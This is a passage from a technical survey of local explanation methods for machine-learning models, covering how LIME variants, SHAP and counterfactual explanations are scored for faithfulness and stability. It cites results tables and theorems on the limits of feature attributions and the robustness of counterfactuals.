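| 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| 2.25 (LIME's default) | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| 4.0 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.185 |

The hinges helped most in small regions, where the linear fit was already good. At LIME's default width, they reduced the error only from 14.5 to 13.9 percentage points, presumably because the model was too complicated over a region that wide for a few hinges to approximate. HF-LIME did worse than LEMON in two of the 90 comparisons. In one, the difference was only 0.001. In the other, for the neural network trained on breast cancer data, HF-LIME's error at the default width was 0.287, compared with 0.228 for LEMON.

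Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a different flexible surrogate. Their method, NDT-LIME, works as follows:

1. Sample around the input, query the model and fit an ordinary decision tree to the weighted results.
2. Rewrite the tree as a small neural network, with one unit for each split and one for each leaf.
3. Replace each yes/no split with a smooth curve, so that an input near the threshold goes partly each way.
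4. Adjust all the splits and leaves together by gradient descent, to bring the surrogate's outputs closer to the model's.

One study explained the predictions of a neural network with four hidden layers on eight datasets, and measured the R² between each linear surrogate and the network on samples around each input.

| Dataset | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
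| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |

As the linear column shows, a straight line accounted for more than 86% of the variation on two datasets and less than 56% on the other six. On Ames Housing it beat both alternatives, so extra flexibility doesn't always help. On California Housing the ordinary tree made most of the improvement before any neural refinement.

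The neural version was also less consistent between runs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeated each explanation with new samples and compared the resulting feature weights by cosine similarity, where 1 means identical proportions. On the digits data, the linear surrogate scored 0.980 and the neural tree 0.816. They suggest that this variation may increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but this is little help to someone who runs the method once and can't tell which version they got.

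Both methods give up some readability to gain accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues write that MARS is about as interpretable as linear regression, but they left the citation blank and didn't test the claim with people. A linear formula has one number per feature, while a formula with hinges makes the reader follow several slopes per feature, the points where they change, and possibly products of features.

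HF-LIME avoids this by combining the coefficients of all the hinges that involve a feature into one number, but that number can be badly misleading. For example, the line x − t, which has slope 1, equals max(0, x − t) − max(0, t − x), so its two hinges have coefficients of 1 and −1. If the method adds them, a feature with a steady effect gets a total of zero.

With NDT-LIME, a user can read the input's path through the tree as a set of rules, but these rules are approximate because the splits are smooth and other leaves also contribute to the output. A user can instead take the surrogate's gradient at the input as a list of feature weights. That list is as short as LIME's, but it gives only the slope at one point and leaves out the bends that made the surrogate accurate.

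## How faithfulness is measured and what the scores show

HF-LIME and NDT-LIME, from the previous section, usually fit a model better than a straight line does, but how much better depends on how one measures the fit. A fidelity score combines a model output (usually a probability or a class), a measure of error, and a test region, which is the set of inputs used to compare the surrogate with the model. Changing any of the three can change which explanation looks best.

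Changing the test region alone can reverse the result. For the earlier score f(x) = x³ − 0.25x, explained at x = 0, the best straight line has a slope of −0.226 when inputs are spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2. When they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the slope is 0.35. The table gives the R² of both lines in both regions.

| | Tested from −0.2 to 0.2 | Tested from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Line fitted from −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.998 | −1.10 |
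| Line fitted from −1 to 1 | −5.48 | 0.64 |

An R² of 0 means the line does no better than a constant equal to the model's average output in the test region, and a negative R² means it does worse. Each line fits its own region much better than the other line does, but has a negative R² in the other region. If a study tests only one region, the choice of region therefore determines which line scores better.

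### Outputs and error measures

The simplest error measure is the average squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the model's. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) interprets the squared difference as the extra expected error from using the surrogate instead of the model, assuming the model is right. For example, suppose the model's probability of default is 0.7 and the surrogate's is 0.5. If 70% of such borrowers default, the expected squared error is 0.21 for the model's forecast and 0.25 for the surrogate's. The difference is 0.04, which equals (0.7 − 0.5)².

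R² is one minus the ratio of the surrogate's mean squared error to the variance of the model's outputs, so it can be low despite small errors where the outputs barely vary. If the model's probabilities in a region are spread evenly between 0.97 and 0.99, a surrogate that is always off by one percentage point has an R² of −2, although few users would mind the error.

R² can also rise because the surrogate uses different features. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's median R² rose to 0.620 when binning was turned on. The surrogate was then fitted to bins instead of the original features, so a user may learn less from it about the effect of one more year of age.

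Class agreement is the share of test inputs that the surrogate and the model put in the same class. It treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same answer. If the test region lies entirely on one side of the boundary, a surrogate that always predicts that side's class scores 100%. ABLE was designed to avoid this problem.

Any measure of faithfulness should use test inputs that the surrogate wasn't fitted to. Han and colleagues point out that implementations of LIME don't set aside samples for testing, so a surrogate fitted to few samples can look more accurate than it is.

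A high score also doesn't mean the surrogate describes the real world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some matched their networks closely but predicted the real outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. These surrogates had missed the part of the networks' behavior that made them better than simpler models.

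### Errors near the explained input

An average over a wide region can hide large errors close to the input. Burger generated 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents (the "two moons" dataset) and trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to tell the crescents apart. Burger then explained the network's predictions at 50 points where its probability was between 0.49 and 0.51, practically on the boundary. For each point, Burger drew 3,000 samples from a normal distribution centered on it, with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, fitted a logistic regression to them, and tested it on 4,500 new samples.

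Burger also measured *Target-Model Skill*, which compares the surrogate with a simple reference:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's squared error)/(reference's squared error).

The reference here is a constant, the network's average probability over the fitting samples. A skill of 1 means exact agreement with the network, 0 means no improvement on the constant, and a negative value means the constant matches the network more closely.

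| Distance from the input | Share of test samples | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighborhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

The surrogate's squared error was about twice as large near the input as over the whole neighborhood, with typical gaps in probability of 33 and 23 percentage points. Fewer than one in 20 test samples fell near the input, so the errors there barely affect the overall score. At the explained inputs, where the network's probability is about 50%, the surrogate was off by 19 points on average.

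Over the whole neighborhood, this skill is almost the same as R² on new samples. Near the input, the mean R² could be no higher than 0.258, because its constant baseline would be the average output in that small region, which fits the region at least as well as the neighborhood's average does.

The experiment shows that a surrogate can have a good overall score and still fit poorly where the user most needs a good fit. It doesn't show that LIME makes errors of this size. The surrogates gave no extra weight to nearby samples, and the crescents are only about three units across, so a standard deviation of 1 covers much of the dataset. Burger also chose only inputs on the boundary, where a network's probability often changes quickly. Fitting the surrogate to the network's probabilities instead of its classes made almost no difference.

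Testing near the input is harder with more features. With ten features and the same sampling, only one or two samples in a billion would fall within 0.3 of the input. Measuring the error there requires deliberately drawing test samples from that region.

### Samples that could not exist

A surrogate can also learn from inputs that no real person or object could have. Burger distinguishes these impossible samples from unusual ones because the two have different causes.

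Adding independent noise to correlated features produces unusual samples. In the breast cancer data, mean radius and mean perimeter have a correlation of 0.998. Burger set a threshold for unusual records, which about 10% of real records exceed. With independent noise, 66.4% of the samples exceeded it, compared with 11.7% when the noise had the same correlations as the data. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, 7.5% exceeded it with independent noise and 7.3% with correlated noise.

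Sampling with noise that matches the correlations in the data doesn't prevent impossible samples. Burger used five numerical features from the Adult census data and drew 5,000 samples around each of 250 people. An impossible value, such as a negative age or a work week of more than 168 hours, appeared in 72.9% of samples with independent noise and 73.2% with correlated noise.

Most of the violations were negative capital gains or losses. If a person has zero for both, symmetric independent noise makes each negative half the time, so about 75% of samples have at least one impossible value. When Burger instead drew samples from the 150 most similar real records, none broke a limit.

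The 73% figure depends heavily on those two columns and is not a result about LIME. On six Adult features excluding capital gains and losses, LIME's own sampling broke physical limits in only 0.2% of samples, although nearly all samples had fractional ages or working hours. Impossible samples don't prove that a surrogate is inaccurate, and someone testing a model's robustness may want them. But a fidelity score that includes them partly measures how well the surrogate agrees with the model on people who can't exist.

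### Equal accuracy with different weights

Users of LIME read the surrogate's weights, but a fidelity score measures only how well its predictions match the model's. Burger's third experiment shows how far the weights and the score can diverge. A random forest predicted income from the six Adult features, and Burger explained its predictions for 250 people with LIME's fitting procedure, changing only the samples used to fit the surrogates. Burger then compared each surrogate's predictions with the forest's on the 50 most similar people in held-out data.

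| Samples used for fitting | Squared error on similar people | Average error at the input | Top feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real people | 0.0064 | 0.043 | (reference) |
| Similar real people, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8% |
| The same people with every column shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20% |
| LIME's own sampling | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90% |

Shuffling each column keeps the same ages, jobs and working hours but combines them at random. Shuffling changed the most important feature for 20% of people, compared with 8% when a new sample was drawn, but it hardly changed the error on similar people.

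Two formulas can make the same predictions with different weights when their features are correlated. If x1 and x2 are always equal among the test inputs, 0.6x1 and 0.6x2 fit equally well, but x1 looks decisive in the first formula and irrelevant in the second. A low error therefore can't confirm that the weights are right. The experiment doesn't show that any of the weights are wrong either, since Burger had no correct weights to compare them with.

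LIME's own sampling had nearly three times the error, but the test put it at a disadvantage because LIME sampled from the whole training population, while the test used only similar people. Burger accepts that the comparison can't isolate one cause.

Koriche and colleagues use a second score, *relevance error*, that is closer to what a reader might infer from a formula. It is the average squared difference between the model's output for the explained input and its outputs for all inputs to which the formula gives the same value. If the formula gives two applicants the same value but the model approves only one, the relevance error rises.

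The two scores can rank methods differently. Koriche and colleagues found that LIME always had a higher relevance error than their own methods but sometimes had a lower fidelity error, because they force their formulas to match the model exactly at the explained input and LIME doesn't. The comparison on relevance error favors their methods, which they designed to reduce it.

They also prove that, for a formula with k features that matches the model at the input, the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error, where σ sets how tightly the samples cluster around the input. With five features, the factor is 32 when σ = 0, which makes every combination of features equally likely, and about 1.3 when σ = 3. A small fidelity error therefore guarantees a small relevance error only if the samples cluster tightly around the input.

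### Deletion tests

Other tests use the weights directly. A deletion test removes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) uses two common versions. *Comprehensiveness* is high if removing the top features changes the prediction a lot, and *sufficiency* is good if the top features alone reproduce the prediction.

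Deletion tests can mislead when one feature can replace another. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a job or a guarantor. For an applicant with both, removing either one doesn't change the decision, so an explanation that correctly gives weight to the job would fail a test that removes only the job.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) raise two more objections in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*. First, an input with missing features may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it is a poor guide to how the model treats normal inputs. Second, deletion can make different inputs identical. If two reviews differ only in whether the last word is "good" or "bad", deleting that word leaves the same text, which the model puts in one class. The test then counts the explanation as a failure for one of the reviews, even though the last word decided the class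 of both.

One proposed measure of faithfulness changes the features an explanation ranks highest instead of deleting them. For each explanation, the test searches for a small change to those features alone that alters the predicted class. The score is the share of searches that succeed divided by the average distance of the changes. In the original tests, this score was among those that agreed best with the known important features of a logistic regression. But short distances can make up for failures, so a method that succeeds every time at an average distance of 2 gets the same score as one that succeeds half the time at an average distance of 1.

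Published scores can also leave out the inputs on which a method did worst. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) tested LIME on 150 electrical signals, using a regression penalty that pushes small weights to zero. For 86 of the signals, more than half, every weight in LIME's final explanation was zero. The published scores cover only the other 64. On those, LIME scored 0.769 and the baseline scored 0.726 in an insertion test, which adds the top features back and gives a higher score when the prediction recovers faster. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

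### Scoring counterfactuals

Checking whether a counterfactual changes the predicted class takes one model query and no test region. To compare methods, researchers report validity, which is the share of counterfactuals that pass this check, along with the counterfactuals' average distance from the original inputs, the share of features they change, and their plausibility.

Plausibility is the hardest of these to measure. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) measures it as Altmeyer and colleagues did, by the average distance from the counterfactual to the training examples in the target class. This measure can fail when a class has several clusters. If half of the approved applicants are at 0 on some scale and half are at 10, a counterfactual at 5 has an average distance of 5, and so does one at 0. The two get the same plausibility score, although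 no approved applicant is near 5.

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a model of the data distribution and measures how probable each counterfactual is under it. The benchmark runs 14 methods on 18 datasets with the same data splits, classifiers and preprocessing. Earlier studies varied all of these, so differences between methods might have come from the setup. On the seven classification datasets presented in detail, most methods for explaining single predictions had perfect validity, so comparing them depends on the other measures.

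Improving one score often worsens another. The method in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) produced counterfactuals that were more plausible than those of the methods it was compared with, but also farther from the original. On one dataset, all of its counterfactuals were valid, compared with 36% for Glacier, an earlier method, but its changes were about twice as large. A search that stops before reaching the boundary also produces small changes, so Glacier's smaller changes are an advantage only when they alter the prediction.

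### What a counterfactual implies about other inputs

A confirmed counterfactual proves that the model puts that particular input in the other class, but little else. For example, a bank's model that would approve an applicant at £45,000 might still reject her at £46,000.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. It calls an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction didn't already rule out. A counterfactual that merely changes the class is uninformative if we know only that the model is continuous, or that it is a decision tree of unlimited depth. The model could still give any combination of classes to almost any finite set of other inputs.

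A *provably nearest* counterfactual guarantees that every closer input has the original class. In the curved loan model, the nearest boundary point is 0.236 from the applicant, so the model refuses everyone within that distance of her. Heuristic searches do not provide this guarantee, but OCEAN and CPCF do for tree ensembles, because they return provably optimal counterfactuals. Günther and colleagues' claim that no practical method provides it is therefore too strong.

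If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, every point within s/L of a counterfactual that scores s above the boundary has the same class as the counterfactual. The linear loan model has L = 1, so for an approved point with a score of 0.1, all points within a distance of 0.1 are also approved. If a bank reported s and L with the counterfactual, the applicant would know how much room for error she has.

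If a model's slope can change arbitrarily fast, its gradient at an input is uninformative, because the model can behave in any way just beyond that input. The gradient becomes informative if there is a limit on how fast the slope can change. Günther and colleagues describe LIME as a variant of the gradient, but their proof covers only explanations that can be calculated from the gradient at the input alone. LIME also uses the model's outputs at other points, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

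These results concern what follows with certainty, but trained models are usually more regular than the functions in the proofs. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for debugging, but are more concerned about decisions such as loans, where someone may rely on an explanation without evidence that the model is simple enough to support it.

### No method is best everywhere

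Han and colleagues prove that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and plain gradients, fit a linear formula to the model in some neighborhood. The methods differ only in the neighborhood and the error they minimize, so they can disagree about the same prediction even when none of them contains a mistake.

It also leads to a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any formula of the same type as the explanation could achieve over all inputs. However well the explanation fits one neighborhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least d. This is because every formula of that type has an error of at least d at some input, and one can always choose a neighborhood that includes that input.

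For the cubic score between −1 and 1, the best line for this purpose has a slope of 0.5 and a maximum error of 0.25, so every other line is off by at least 0.25 somewhere in that range. If the model is linear, d is 0 and one formula can be right everywhere.

The theorem means that nobody can name the best method without first specifying a neighborhood. Some methods may still be better than others in the region a user cares about, and the neighborhood where an explanation fails may be irrelevant to that user.

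Han and colleagues demonstrated this on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For 100 test inputs, they altered the features that each method ranked *lowest*, which should hardly change the output if the ranking is right. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and three similar methods did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best. In each test, the best methods were those that use the same kind of change to create their neighborhoods.

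### Impossibility results for feature weights

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove a stronger result for fewer methods. The result applies to methods whose weights add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline average, and which score features separately when those features don't interact. Examples are SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

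The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline data lie outside that range.
- The possible models include enough functions made of linear pieces, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size.

Under these assumptions, a user who knows only a feature's weight has no method guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting whether raising the feature would raise the output.

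In a model with one feature, the feature's SHAP value is the output for the applicant minus the average output over the baseline. We can give that average any value by changing the model far from the applicant, without changing whether the output rises or falls near her. The same SHAP value is therefore compatible with opposite advice about whether to raise or lower the feature.

This is a worst case, but the problem also occurs with simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider curves of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the weight has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these curves.

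The theorem doesn't cover LIME, whose weights don't have to add up to a particular total, or plain gradients, which correctly identify the effect of a sufficiently small change. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether each method could be used to determine which way to change a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it, using five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME, with small noise and no bins, did much better than guessing in some tabular tests but not others, and no method did well on images.

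They recommend querying the model about the exact question instead. To find out whether small changes in ten features matter, they calculate that about 20,000 queries, four times LIME's default for tables, would guarantee detecting a real effect more than 90% of the time and never reporting a false one, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that even for much simpler models, separate weights for each feature can't represent some functions that have only one group of correlated features. It recommends giving weights to groups instead. Separate weights have a similar problem representing the rule of the bank that wants both a job and a guarantor, which a weight for the pair would solve.

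These limits apply even when everyone is honest. Several studies cited by Günther and colleagues show that a developer can also deliberately build a model for which methods such as LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

### Comparisons on the same inputs

The fairest comparisons give every method the same models and test inputs. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares LIME and SHAP this way, using groups of models that perform about equally well on the same data. Its faithfulness score is a rank correlation, so random weights would score about 0.

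| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.711 | 0.626 |
| Wine Quality | 0.313 | 0.290 |

LIME scored slightly higher on both datasets, but scores varied far more between datasets than between methods. Scores of 0.6 in one study and 0.3 in another are therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid this problem by building small neural networks by hand, so that they know what each feature does. In one network, how much a person's salary counts depends on whether they are young or old. In another, some features add the same amount to every class's score. Softmax cancels these additions, so the features can't affect the prediction and should get no weight. The benchmark measures how far each method's weights are from the expected ones. Through it, Lee and colleagues also found a discrepancy in how a popular library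 implements one of the methods.

Even here, the expected weights depend on a convention. In one test, a feature has a meaningful value of zero, such as a heart rate of 0, and Lee and colleagues expect it to get a nonzero weight. A method that multiplies a feature's effect by its value gives this feature a weight of zero. That weight is correct under the method's own definition, so the low score reflects a disagreement about what the weight should mean.

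## Stability under resampling, small input changes and retraining

A fidelity score describes one explanation from one run of the method on one version of a model. The method may give a different explanation when it is run again, when the applicant's income is £10 higher, or after the bank retrains its model. These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

### A measure for each kind of change

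We can measure stability between runs by explaining the same input many times with new random samples. The variance of each coefficient shows how far to trust it. If a coefficient averages 0.3, its sign is reliable when it typically varies by 0.02 but not when it varies by 0.4.

Many readers look only at which features come top, so researchers also compare lists with the Jaccard index, the measure from ABLE's tests. Two top-five lists that share four features score 4/6. The index ignores order, so if one run ranks income first and debt second and the next run reverses them, the top-two lists score a perfect 1, while the top-one lists score 0. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, therefore report the index for every length from one to five. (Their method is not the similarly named s-LIME of 2022, which changes where LIME samples.)

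For small input changes, the usual measure is the local Lipschitz estimate. It compares the explanation e(x) with the explanations of inputs x′ within a short distance of x and takes the largest value of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖/‖x − x′‖.

If moving an input by 0.1 changes the weights of its local surrogate by 0.6, the ratio of weight change to input change is 6. For counterfactuals, the same ratio uses the change in the counterfactual's position instead of the change in weights.

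A simple way to test whether counterfactuals remain valid after retraining is to submit them to the new model and measure the share that still get the desired class.

Explanations also change with the method's settings, as *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) notes. Changing the kernel width can even flip a coefficient's sign, as earlier examples showed.

### Early evidence from nearby inputs

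*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) used the Lipschitz estimate to test LIME, SHAP and several gradient-based methods. LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier with two features but varied considerably between neighboring points for a small neural network. On handwritten digits, noise that barely changed the network's predicted probability still changed the explanations, and LIME was the most sensitive method.

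Gradient-based methods did better overall but had the same problem. In one example, a network assigned probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 to two almost indistinguishable photographs of a bull mastiff, yet their gradient maps were very different.

The estimate can mix sensitivity to the input with noise between runs. If two runs at the same point differ by 0.05 and the neighboring point is 0.01 away, the noise alone can contribute 5 to the ratio. This probably matters more for images, where LIME has many coefficients to estimate, than for the example with two features. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos give separate scores for reruns and for "regularity", the average cosine similarity between an input's explanation and those of its nearest neighbors in the data.

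### How a narrow kernel wastes samples

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces much of LIME's variation between runs to its kernel. LIME draws samples without regard to their distance from the input, then weights them by that distance. Suppose an image has 20 superpixels, each with a 50% chance of being switched off, and a sample with k of them off has the weight exp(−k/σ²). With σ = 0.25, a sample with one superpixel off has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a typical sample, with ten off, has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰.

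About one sample in 50,000 has fewer than two superpixels off. In a run of 1,000 samples, the one closest to the original image usually has three or four off, and each additional superpixel off divides a sample's weight by about nine million. The fit therefore depends entirely on the few samples tied for closest, which are not enough to determine 20 coefficients. The ridge penalty pulls the coefficients toward zero, and their order depends mostly on chance.

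Tan and colleagues correctly give 0.25 as LIME's default kernel width for images, but the LIME package combines it with cosine distance, which gives a sample with half its superpixels switched off a weight of about 0.5. The extreme weights arise when someone applies such a narrow kernel to the number of superpixels switched off, so they don't affect everyone who runs the package.

Even with cosine distance, more superpixels and narrower kernels require more samples. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that a certain number of samples is enough to bring the coefficients within a chosen error. Halving the error multiplies this number by 4, and doubling the number of superpixels multiplies it by at least 128. The formula also contains the factor e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width, so the number grows very rapidly as the kernel narrows. The guaranteed number is far too high to use for planning, and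 Garreau and Mardaoui call the guarantee quite poor for many superpixels or small widths.

### Steadier surrogates

S-LIME keeps LIME's sampling but decides how many samples to take:

1. Draw an initial set, such as 1,000 samples, and add features to the formula one at a time. The next feature is the one most correlated with what the formula doesn't yet account for.
2. Compare the two strongest candidates, and test whether the leader would probably still lead with a new set of samples.
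3. If it would, add it. If not, estimate how many samples would settle the question, draw that many and start again.

Step 3 estimates the number of samples needed as n(Zα/Zp)², where n is the current number of samples, Zp is the size of the lead relative to its sampling noise, and Zα is the size required by the test, which is 1.645 at the 5% level. If Zp is only 0.8 with 1,000 samples, the method needs about 1,000 × (1.645/0.8)², or 4,200 samples.

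Zhou and colleagues ran LIME and S-LIME 20 times each on the same inputs. One input was a breast cancer case that a random forest had classified. Another was a hospital patient whose sepsis risk a recurrent neural network had predicted from 600 features (25 measurements in each of 24 hours). The table gives the average Jaccard index between runs.

| Features in the list | Cancer, LIME | Cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
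|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The 0.61 for LIME is consistent with 15 runs ranking one feature first and five runs ranking another first. For the sepsis patient, two runs of LIME usually disagreed even about which feature was most important.

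The comparison is uneven because LIME had 1,000 samples, while S-LIME could take up to 10,000 for the cancer case and 100,000 for the sepsis patient. Much of the gain may come from using more samples, and S-LIME's own contribution is to decide when to stop sampling. If two features matter equally, no number of samples can separate them, so the method needs an upper limit on samples. More samples also don't make a linear formula suitable. Zhou and colleagues warn that a few features may not be enough to approximate a recurrent network.

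Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, combine the samples with prior knowledge about the weights. In the simplest case, with one feature, the resulting weight is

(λ × prior weight + m × sampled weight)/(λ + m),

where λ is the number of samples that the prior counts for and m is the effective number of new ones. Suppose the prior weight is 0.3, λ is 200 and m is 100. If two runs give sampled weights of 0.5 and 0.1, BayLIME returns 0.37 and 0.23, so the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.13.

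Zhao and colleagues explained each of several house-price predictions 200 times. When LIME used fewer than about 200 samples, its feature rankings agreed poorly from one repeat to the next. BayLIME, which adds a prior to LIME, gave more consistent rankings when the prior was strong, but did no better than LIME without an informative prior.

A prior can also make explanations more accurate. Zhao and colleagues tested networks with a backdoor, which makes them misclassify any image containing a particular small patch. They used a detection tool's estimate of the patch as the prior, and scored each explanation by how well the area it highlighted overlapped the true patch, with 1 being a perfect match. BayLIME scored 0.406 and 0.637 on two kinds of backdoor, compared with 0.385 and 0.599 for LIME. These gains are small, but the tool's own estimates scored only 0 and 0.15.

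A prior can make explanations more stable by adding information that isn't about the prediction being explained. If the prior consists of explanations for similar applicants, it pulls each applicant's explanation toward the group's average and may hide what is unusual about that person. Zhao and colleagues accept that a bad prior could make the explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) removes the randomness from LIME. It divides the training data into clusters of similar records, finds the cluster of the record nearest to the input, and fits a linear regression to the whole cluster. Over ten runs on three medical datasets, the Jaccard distance between explanations (1 minus the Jaccard index) was always 0. LIME's ranged from 0.09 to 0.18 for random forests and from 0.39 to 0.58 for neural networks.

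A score of 0 is expected because DLIME has no random step. Fixing LIME's random seed would also produce a score of 0 without improving the explanation. DLIME also loses most of LIME's locality because it split each training set into only two clusters and used one as the neighborhood. The hepatitis training set had only 64 records. DLIME needs access to training data, and Zafar and Khan didn't report how well the regressions matched the models.

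GLIME uses LIME's kernel to draw samples rather than to weight them. One version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each superpixel on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and weights all samples equally. As the number of samples grows, it converges to the same explanation as LIME with the same kernel. Tan and colleagues tested it on 100 photographs with σ = 0.25. The top 20 superpixels from two LIME runs had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME was stable with 200 to 400.

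At σ = 0.25, the formula keeps each superpixel on with a probability of 0.9999999, so for an image with 50 superpixels, all 400 samples would almost always be copies of the original. A regression on identical samples gives the same answer every time, but that answer contains no information about which superpixels matter. A wider kernel is much more useful. At σ = 1, each superpixel stays on 73% of the time, so the samples vary but are still closer to the original than LIME's.

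Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds small random noise to the image instead of switching parts off. This avoids the problem of identical samples, but its weights describe the effect of small changes rather than of removing a part of the image. ABLE instead fits to pairs of points at the boundary. It had the best stability, or tied for the best, in 12 of the 18 cases that Khadka and colleagues tested.

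### When the input moves slightly

LIME's bins cause abrupt instability that more samples can't remove. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that every input in a given combination of bins gets the same explanation, which can change completely when the input crosses the edge of a bin. In the earlier example with four income bins, the weight jumps from −0.133 to +0.133 at the middle edge. Two applicants whose incomes differ by a pound can therefore get weights with opposite signs, even if the model's predictions for them are almost identical.

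Without bins, there is a limit to how fast the weights can change, and it is lower for smoother models and larger neighborhoods. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves this for a version of LIME that uses continuous noise. The limit is proportional to the model's steepest slope and halves when the spread of the noise doubles. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) gives a similar result for SHAP. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of L2 distance, the weights for d features change by at most 2√d × L per unit.

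Nearest boundary points have no such limit. Suppose a model refuses everyone between the vertical lines x1 = 0 and x1 = 2 and approves everyone outside them. An applicant at x1 = 0.99 has her nearest boundary point on the left line, while an applicant at x1 = 1.01 has hers on the right line. The applicants are 0.02 apart and their boundary points are 2 apart, a ratio of 100. This ratio grows without limit as the two applicants approach the middle from opposite sides.

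The exact distance to the boundary can't change by more than the input does. Both applicants, for example, are 0.99 away from it. If one applicant is a distance D from the boundary and another is a distance s from her, the second can reach the same boundary point by moving at most D + s. This is a good reason to trust the distance as a measure of confidence, as Yousefzadeh and O'Leary use it, more than the particular point that a search returns.

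*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, describes a proof that traditional methods may be unable to keep the ratio below any fixed limit. The researchers who proved this recommend returning a varied set of counterfactuals instead of a single one. Both applicants in the drawing would then receive a point on each line. More worryingly, the survey also reports that researchers trained neural networks so that a counterfactual search always found smaller changes for one group than for a protected group.

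### After the model changes

A point exactly on the boundary has no margin, so it is the first to fail. In the linear loan example, the applicant's nearest boundary point is (0.884, 0.488). If retraining changes the constant in the bank's formula from −1 to −1.01, this point scores −0.01 and the bank refuses her, but if the constant becomes −0.99, she gets the loan. If shifts in either direction are equally likely, the bank refuses her half the time, however small the shifts are. A point with a score of 0.1 is still approved if the constant falls by less than 0.1, but reaching it takes a change of 0.58 instead of 0.48.

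Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets. They then made 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change, including new starting weights, resampled training data and different architectures. Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method kept the desired class in only 52% to 68% of the altered models, depending on the dataset.

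The altered models' predictions matched the originals' much more often on ordinary data. Retraining with new random starting weights changed an average of 4.6% of test predictions. On the FICO credit data, the five original networks, which differed only in their starting weights, had balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) between 72.7% and 73.5%, so a bank would have little reason to choose between them on accuracy. Yet on the breast cancer data, new starting weights reversed the predictions for half of the counterfactuals. The predictions of equally accurate models differ mostly for inputs near their boundaries, where a counterfactual search stops.

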